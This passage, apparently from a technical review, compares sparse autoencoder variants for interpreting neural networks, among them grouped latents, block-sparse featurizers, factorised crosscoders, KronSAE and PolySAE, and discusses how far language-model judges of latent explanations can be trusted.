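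The last row is the comparison's closest measure of readability, and SASA did worst on it. The score comes from testing a language model's descriptions of the units on new texts, as explained earlier. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group is harder to describe when it combines several related things. For instance, one GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons in separate regions of its subspace. It could be a single feature for time or four related features that share a group.

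Dalili and Mahdavi also edited groups in Mistral-7B, a larger language model. Removing the month group's subspace from an activation lowered the probability that the next word would be a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. In another test, adding a vector from the same group raised this probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while a random vector of the same length raised it only to 5.9%. The edits therefore changed the topic as intended, but these tests did not measure whether changing the latents within the group could select a particular month.

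### Why an earlier attempt failed

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes an unsuccessful attempt to group latents. The forum post, by one of the researchers who had found circular features in language models, covers several months of work with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann. They penalized the sum of the groups' norms, similar to the group-lasso version, but kept the usual rule that latents cannot be negative.

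The first experiment used synthetic data made from 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, with about 16 circles present at a time. Ordinary SAEs found the planes of the circles, but doubling the number of latents roughly doubled the number per circle, which is the splitting that grouping latents was meant to prevent.

With groups of two, the atoms in each group became copies of each other because this lowered the penalty on the group's norm. A single latent of 1 gives a norm of 1, while two identical atoms with latents of ½ add the same pattern with a norm of only 0.71. An extra penalty on similar atoms fixed this, but the SAE still learned several groups for each circle.

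Some of the failure with circles was unavoidable. Two perpendicular atoms with non-negative latents can reach only a quarter of a plane, so covering a whole circle takes at least four such groups. Later methods allow negative latents within a block, and Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that this change mattered for every version they tried. The failure is therefore weak evidence against blocks that allow negative latents.

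The results on GPT-2 are harder to dismiss. Latents in the same group were related in meaning, but the groups revealed little structure that clustering ordinary latents would have missed. It still took many latents to represent weekdays and months. The post also questions how to measure success, since a group of related latents could be one multidimensional feature or several features that tend to occur together. SASA's group for days, months, years and seasons is ambiguous in the same way.

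### A block can still mix or split features

Training can split a feature across several blocks even when one block is large enough to hold it. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) cites an analysis by Jerpelea and Ananthram in which known artificial features still split across Grassmannian blocks, with two blocks sometimes capturing complementary parts of one feature.

Chang and Krutsylo address this by guiding training with outlines of objects in photographs. They trained 75 blocks on DINOv3, then had language models judge whether pairs of the image regions that most strongly activated each block shared a specific object, part or material. The guided blocks scored 93.4%, while blocks that used the object labels in the training loss but did not start from the outlines scored 67.9%. The content of a block therefore depends heavily on how training starts, as it did for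 archetypal atoms. Because these scores come from language models, they have the same limits as the automated tests described earlier.

Even a block that contains exactly one feature may not have readable axes. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge this and say they often have to interpret groups by hand. To interpret a block, a person has to choose axes, inspect examples from different regions and decide what changes between them, whereas a ranked list of examples is often enough to suggest a label for an ordinary latent.

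However, subspaces may be easier to reproduce than individual atoms. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) used latents that depend on products of neuron values and can therefore respond to curved regions. Their autoencoders learned different dictionaries under different constraints but recovered the same input subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also found reproducible subspaces in ordinary SAEs. If the network determines a plane but not the axes within it, a claim about the plane is safer than a claim about either of the atoms that span it.

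It is also unclear how widely blocks apply. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks do not suit language or video, where features may be hierarchical or change over time. SASA's lower absorption suggests that blocks can still help with some language features.

### Blocks of rank-one atoms

A block-sparse decoder controls which atoms are active together but lets each atom have any shape, while a rank-one decoder restricts the shape of each atom and lets atoms combine in any way the sparsity rule allows. The results for block-sparse decoders are therefore not evidence that rank-one atoms are more readable.

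Rank-one atoms and blocks could be combined in an SAE trained on pixels. Suppose three rank-one atoms have the same row and column vectors, but one is red, one green and one blue. As a block, they represent a patch with a fixed shape and any colour. The block's latents are the amounts of red, green and blue, so a person could read them without further analysis. An ordinary rank-one decoder would need a separate atom for each colour, or would have to select the three atoms individually.

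A block could also represent the 45° grating that a single rank-one atom cannot. If the block's atoms are the grating's two rank-one patterns, the latents (1, −1) produce the grating and (1, 1) produce its mirror image. A single rank-two atom can represent only one of the two.

Here the rank-one constraint would also prevent the axes from being rotated, because any mixture of both patterns has rank two. The axes would have to be the two patterns themselves, which are both chequered, but a person would find it more natural to have one axis for each slant of the stripes.

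## Do factorised weights help in language models?

Researchers have trained factorised SAEs on language models and compared them directly with ordinary ones, which gives a check on the evidence from images. Among these designs, fmxcoders factorise the weights of both encoder and decoder, KronSAE factorises only the encoder, and PolySAE adds factorised interactions between latents to the decoder. All three improved on ordinary baselines. But none forces an individual atom into a simple form, and in fmxcoders the factorisation seems to help mainly by making training easier.

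### One code for several layers

Information that one layer of a language model adds often persists in later layers, so SAEs trained separately on each layer learn the same feature repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two features persist through five layers and a third, built from them, appears in the last three layers. Separate SAEs would need 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 latents, while a crosscoder would need three.

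A crosscoder combines the activations of all the layers into one code, then reconstructs each layer from it:

z = S(Σ E_ℓᵀ x_ℓ + b) and x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, E_ℓ and D_ℓ are that layer's encoder and decoder weights, b and b_ℓ are offsets, and S sets negative scores to zero and applies the sparsity rule. Separate atoms for each layer matter because a feature's direction often drifts from layer to layer, as Lindsey and colleagues found.

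On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. With large training budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. They thought its features were about as interpretable as those of SAEs, but they based this on informal inspection.

A latent that writes to many layers may still depend on only one or two of them. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues measure this with functional coherence. They set one layer's activations to zero, record the average relative change in the latent's value, and repeat this for every layer. If S_ℓ is the change for layer ℓ, functional coherence is

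c = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / max S_ℓ.

Suppose that removing one layer changes a latent by 80%, removing either of two others changes it by 40%, and removing any of the remaining five has no effect. Then c = 1.6/0.8 = 2. With eight layers, c can range from 1 to 8.

The average was about 2 for an ordinary crosscoder on the language model Pythia-410M. Applying the same formula to the lengths of each latent's atoms gave more than 7. Judging by the decoder's weights alone, the latents would therefore seem to span nearly all the layers, but most depend on very few.

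### Tying the layers together

Demou and colleagues make two changes to the crosscoder. They first factorise its weights with a tensor ring. The ring computes each entry of the decoder's three-way array of weights from three small matrices:

D[j, i, ℓ] = trace(P_j Q_i R_ℓ).

The matrix P_j belongs to neuron j, Q_i to latent i and R_ℓ to layer ℓ, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. If the matrices were single numbers, the array would have rank one and every latent would have the same pattern up to scale. Larger matrices allow the pattern to differ between latents. All latents share the P and R matrices, so a training step that changes them changes every latent's atoms together. The encoder has a separate ring of matrices.

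The other change is layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero for each token, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is missing for about a third of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). A latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours latents that draw on several.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four language models, with 64 latents active per token on average. The probing test covers six text classification tasks, such as identifying a news story's topic or a review's sentiment. For each task, it selects the latent that best separates the classes and measures its F1 score on new texts. The table shows average F1 out of 100 and the share of variance explained.

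| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: SAE on one layer | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| F1: ordinary crosscoder | 67.6 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| F1: factorised | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| F1: factorised and masked | 73.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| Variance: SAE on one layer | 92.6% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| Variance: ordinary crosscoder | 87.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 78.1% |
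| Variance: factorised | 93.6% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Variance: factorised and masked | 93.3% | 99.1% | 97.7% | 86.1% |

Factorisation raised F1 by 11 to 31 points and improved reconstruction for every model. Each figure comes from a single training run, but random variation is unlikely to explain gains this large on all four models.

The comparison with SAEs is less fair, because a crosscoder can use eight layers. The Gemma SAE used layer 19, while the crosscoders covered layers 9 to 16. The baselines may also be weak. If half the texts in a task belong to the class, a latent that always fires has an F1 of 67, which is about as high as the SAEs' averages and well above the averages of three of the ordinary crosscoders.

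### A factorisation that barely restricts the atoms

Demou and colleagues chose ranks that gave the factorised and free versions about the same number of parameters. This leaves the factorised atoms almost unrestricted, so although they are described as "low-rank", they are not much simpler than free atoms.

For GPT-2 Small, each latent of an ordinary crosscoder has 768 × 8 = 6,144 decoder weights. In the factorised version, each latent has its own 244 × 25 matrix Q_i, which contains 6,100 weights. Across the four models, factorisation leaves each latent with about 95% to 99% as many weights of its own. By comparison, a rank-one colour image atom has 67 weights instead of 3,072, or about 2%.

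As with free and rank-one atoms, the best ordinary crosscoder reconstructs the training data at least as well as the best factorised one, because every factorised crosscoder is also an ordinary one. The ordinary crosscoders did worse because training didn't find weights that good. Factorisation probably helped by changing the path of training, since every update to the shared matrices affects all the latents. Demou and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training tokens for both versions, so tuning the ordinary crosscoder separately might narrow the gap.

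Their tests with lower ranks are consistent with this explanation. On Pythia-410M, reducing the number of parameters to an eighth more than doubled the tensor ring's reconstruction error and lowered F1. The results were best at the highest rank they tried, where the constraint was weakest.

The tensor ring's small matrices would be hard to interpret because, like the factors in an unconstrained matrix factorisation, they are not unique. Demou and colleagues also tried writing the array as a sum of rank-one pieces, which are sometimes unique. This reconstructed about as well as the tensor ring, with F1 between 74.3 and 79.0 without masking, but it used 5,866 pieces for GPT-2 Small. Kruskal's condition for uniqueness would require the three k-ranks to add up to at least 11,734, and they can't exceed 768 + 5,866 + 8 = 6,642, so different pieces might produce the same weights.

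### Which change made latents more meaningful?

Functional coherence on Pythia-410M stayed at about 2 with either factorisation or masking alone, but roughly doubled with both. Demou and colleagues suggest that factorisation lets a latent spread to new layers, while masking favours latents that do. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because masking trains latents to work when layers are missing and the coherence test removes a layer.

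Masking also lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points compared with factorisation alone. Latents that depend on more layers are therefore not always better at detecting concepts.

To assess meaning more directly, Demou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the tokens that most strongly activated each latent, with short excerpts of the surrounding text. The model scored each latent separately for shared meaning and for surface patterns such as punctuation or word endings. The researchers counted a latent as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for surface patterns, and as surface if the reverse was true.

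| Model | Ordinary crosscoder: semantic / surface | Semantic share | Factorised and masked: semantic / surface | Semantic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 / 2,948 | 5.1% | 2,045 / 5,934 | 25.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 128 / 3,184 | 3.9% | 1,324 / 9,074 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 / 8,693 | 4.4% | 1,195 / 8,925 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 405 / 6,624 | 5.8% | 3,319 / 4,153 | 44.4% |

The shares exclude latents that fit neither category. On Gemma-2-2B, semantic latents rose from 2.5% to 20.3% of all 16,384 latents.

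The new crosscoders had both factorised weights and masking, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of factorisation, and masking may have contributed much of the gain. The paper's appendices include experiments that vary the masking, the ranks and the type of factorisation, but they contain no judged counts for factorisation alone. In Demou and colleagues' examples from Gemma-2-2B, latents with high functional coherence fired on things like US states or supernatural beings, and latents with low coherence fired on digits or closing brackets. But these ten examples come from the two extremes, so they do not show how closely coherence and meaning are related across the dictionary.

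### How far can the judge be trusted?

Demou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini does not always reliably distinguish shared meaning from a shared grammatical role. Other tests suggest that larger language models agree fairly well with people about SAE latents, while small ones can agree noticeably less.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used an odd-one-out test, in which the judge picks out the text that does not activate a latent. Across 56 latents, people's accuracy correlated at 0.77 to 0.84 with that of four larger models, but at only 0.64 with that of Llama 3.1 8B. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated an automated explanation test on 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74.

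Even capable judge models can disagree about individual explanations. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared GPT-5.6-Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judges of explanations for 250 Gemma features. The two models gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 87.1% of the time on one score and 80.4% on another.

Random errors of this size are unlikely to turn 6% into 44%. A more serious concern is that a judge may consistently reward latents for a property that has little to do with what the language model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, training SAEs on the resulting activations and having a language model explain the latents. In many settings, particularly for the larger models, the explanations scored about as well as those for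 trained models.

The latents of the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few words, so they are easy to explain, but this shows little about what a language model has learned. The judge in *fmxcoders* partly avoids this problem because it scores meaning separately from surface patterns. A latent for a single ordinary word could still count as semantic, so training both kinds of crosscoder on a randomised model would be a useful control.

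### Combined latents are easier to read than their factors

KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues present in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, shows what happens when the decoder stays free. Its encoder first computes a short list of scores called pre-latents, arranged in groups called heads. Each head has m "base" and n "extension" pre-latents, and every pairing of a base with an extension produces one latent. If the pair's scores are u and v, the latent is

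√(uv) if both scores are positive, and 0 otherwise.

A base score of 4 and an extension score of 9 give a latent of 6, the square root of their product. If either score is negative, the latent is off, so the rule works roughly like a logical "and". The usual TopK step then keeps the largest latents. With m = n = 4, eight pre-latents produce 16 latents, which halves the number of encoder weights. The atoms start as sums of the corresponding encoder vectors, but training can move each one freely.

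Kurochkin and colleagues trained KronSAE and ordinary TopK SAEs on the same number of tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, KronSAE tended to have less feature absorption at every sparsity level they tested, with about the same amount of feature splitting. When m was at least 2, its automated explanations scored as well as or better than those for the ordinary SAEs. SASA's groups also reduced absorption, but they lowered explanation scores.

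In one test with 32 active latents, reconstruction was nearly unchanged: KronSAE explained 81.4% of the variance and the TopK SAE explained 80.9%. But using the same encoder in a JumpReLU SAE lowered the variance explained from 81.3% to 79.0%, so the benefit depends on the sparsity rule.

The latents were easier to explain than the pre-latents that produced them. One base pre-latent responded to the suffix "-like", to geographical directions and to spiritual ideas. Pairing it with different extensions separated these meanings:

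| Extension pre-latent | Score | Combined latent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with "than" and "as" | 0.87 | Similarity expressed by "-like" | 0.89 |
| Specific terms, names and abbreviations | 0.66 | Steroids and hormones | 0.84 |
| Spiritual concepts and the word "as" | 0.80 | Spirituality and consciousness | 0.93 |
| Directions and regions | 0.84 | Geographical directions | 0.91 |

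Kurochkin and colleagues give examples from four heads, in which one pre-latent stays fixed while its partner varies. In 13 of the 15 pairings that have a score for the varying partner, the combined latent scored higher than that partner on the automated explanation tests. They selected these examples, but they also report that latents are significantly more interpretable than pre-latents overall.

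A likely reason is that each pre-latent helps produce several latents. With m = n = 4, it takes part in four pairings, so it can carry several meanings while its partner determines which one applies. Reading the pre-latents separately can therefore mislead. The steroid latent is a particularly clear example, because neither of its pre-latents has a description that mentions medicine. People who want to understand a KronSAE should start with the combined latents.

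KronSAE's higher explanation scores should also be read with some caution. Its latents fired on a narrower range of tokens than the TopK SAE's, and Kurochkin and colleagues found that narrower latents tended to score better. The factorised encoder may have separated meanings more cleanly, but it may also have produced more latents for individual words. Heap and colleagues found that such latents can score highly even when the language model has learned nothing. The reduction in absorption is more convincing because that test checks whether latents fire in the cases they should cover.

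### When two features make a third

PolySAE takes a different approach by changing how latents combine. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues motivate it in *PolySAE* with the word "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can add an atom for "star" to an atom for "coffee", but their sum is the same whether the text is about the company or about coffee under the stars. To represent the company separately, it needs another latent. PolySAE can instead add a pattern that depends on the product of the "star" and "coffee" latents. Its decoder is

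x̂ = b + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃,

where y₁ is the usual sum of atoms, y₂ contains products of two latents, and y₃ contains products of three. Training learns the weights λ₂ and λ₃.

With 16,384 latents, there are about 134 million possible pairs, so storing a separate pattern of 768 numbers for each would take about 103 billion numbers. PolySAE instead forms a small set of weighted sums of latents, 64 for GPT-2 Small, and squares each one. Squaring a sum of two latents produces their product:

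(az₁ + bz₂)² = a²z₁² + 2ab z₁z₂ + b²z₂².

Each squared sum then adds its own learned pattern to the output. The cubic terms work the same way. This adds about 3% more parameters on GPT-2 Small. The low-rank constraint applies only to the interactions, so the ordinary atoms remain as flexible as before.

Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE with three sparsity rules on the same four language models that *fmxcoders* used. PolySAE raised average probing F1 in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 12.3 points and about 8 on average. With TopK, F1 rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 Small but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction quality stayed about the same.

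On GPT-2 Small, a decoder with full-rank interactions scored 76.0. Making the interactions low-rank reduced the score to 75.0, and then requiring the weighted sums to use orthogonal directions raised it to 77.9. The improvement therefore did not come from low rank, whose main benefit was to cut the decoder from 37.7 million parameters to 13.3 million. All three versions had interactions, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the interactions rather than from the way the decoder shares its weights.

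GPT-4o-mini also scored 70,000 pairs of latents with non-negligible interactions. For each pair, it was given texts in which both latents fired and rated how well each text matched the concept the two latents suggested together. Of these pairs, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. Texts that activate two latents may often match their combined description even without a useful interaction, so the result would be more informative if compared with scores for pairs with weak interactions.

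The editing test supports the narrower conclusion that training with interactions can produce useful atoms, but it doesn't show that editing the interactions works. For 27 combined concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added the ordinary atoms of both latents to GPT-2's activations, without the interaction terms, and checked whether a target word became more likely. Across 324 combinations of prompt and concept, the target rose in the model's ranking of possible next words 71% of the time. PolySAE's atoms beat those of an ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts, but PolySAE had an advantage because the concepts came from its own interactions.

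Interactions also make the effect of changing a single latent harder to predict. Suppose the decoder adds a pattern p scaled by z₁z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 then adds d₁ + z₂p, so the effect depends on how active the second latent is. In an ordinary SAE, the same change always adds d₁. PolySAE may need fewer latents to represent compound ideas, but anyone editing a latent has to track which others are active.

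### What carries over to images

The results for *fmxcoders* are most relevant to SAEs on the activations of vision models. A vision transformer also has many layers that pass information forward, so researchers could factorise across them in the same way. The results are much less relevant to rank-one image atoms, because factorisation removes most of the freedom of those atoms but almost none of the freedom of the crosscoder's atoms.

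KronSAE's lesson about factors applies most closely to dictionaries whose atoms share parts, such as those that pair every vertical pattern with every horizontal one. If many atoms share a vertical pattern, it may make sense only in combination with a horizontal one. In the standard rank-one form, each atom has its own colour, row and column vectors, so no vector has to fit more than one atom.

Interactions could be useful for images too, because objects in photographs hide one another. If a cup stands in front of a book, adding an atom for the cup to an atom for the book leaves some of the book showing through the cup. A term that depends on both latents could subtract the hidden part. But the right correction depends on how the two objects are arranged, so a decoder that works on pixels might need different corrections for different positions.
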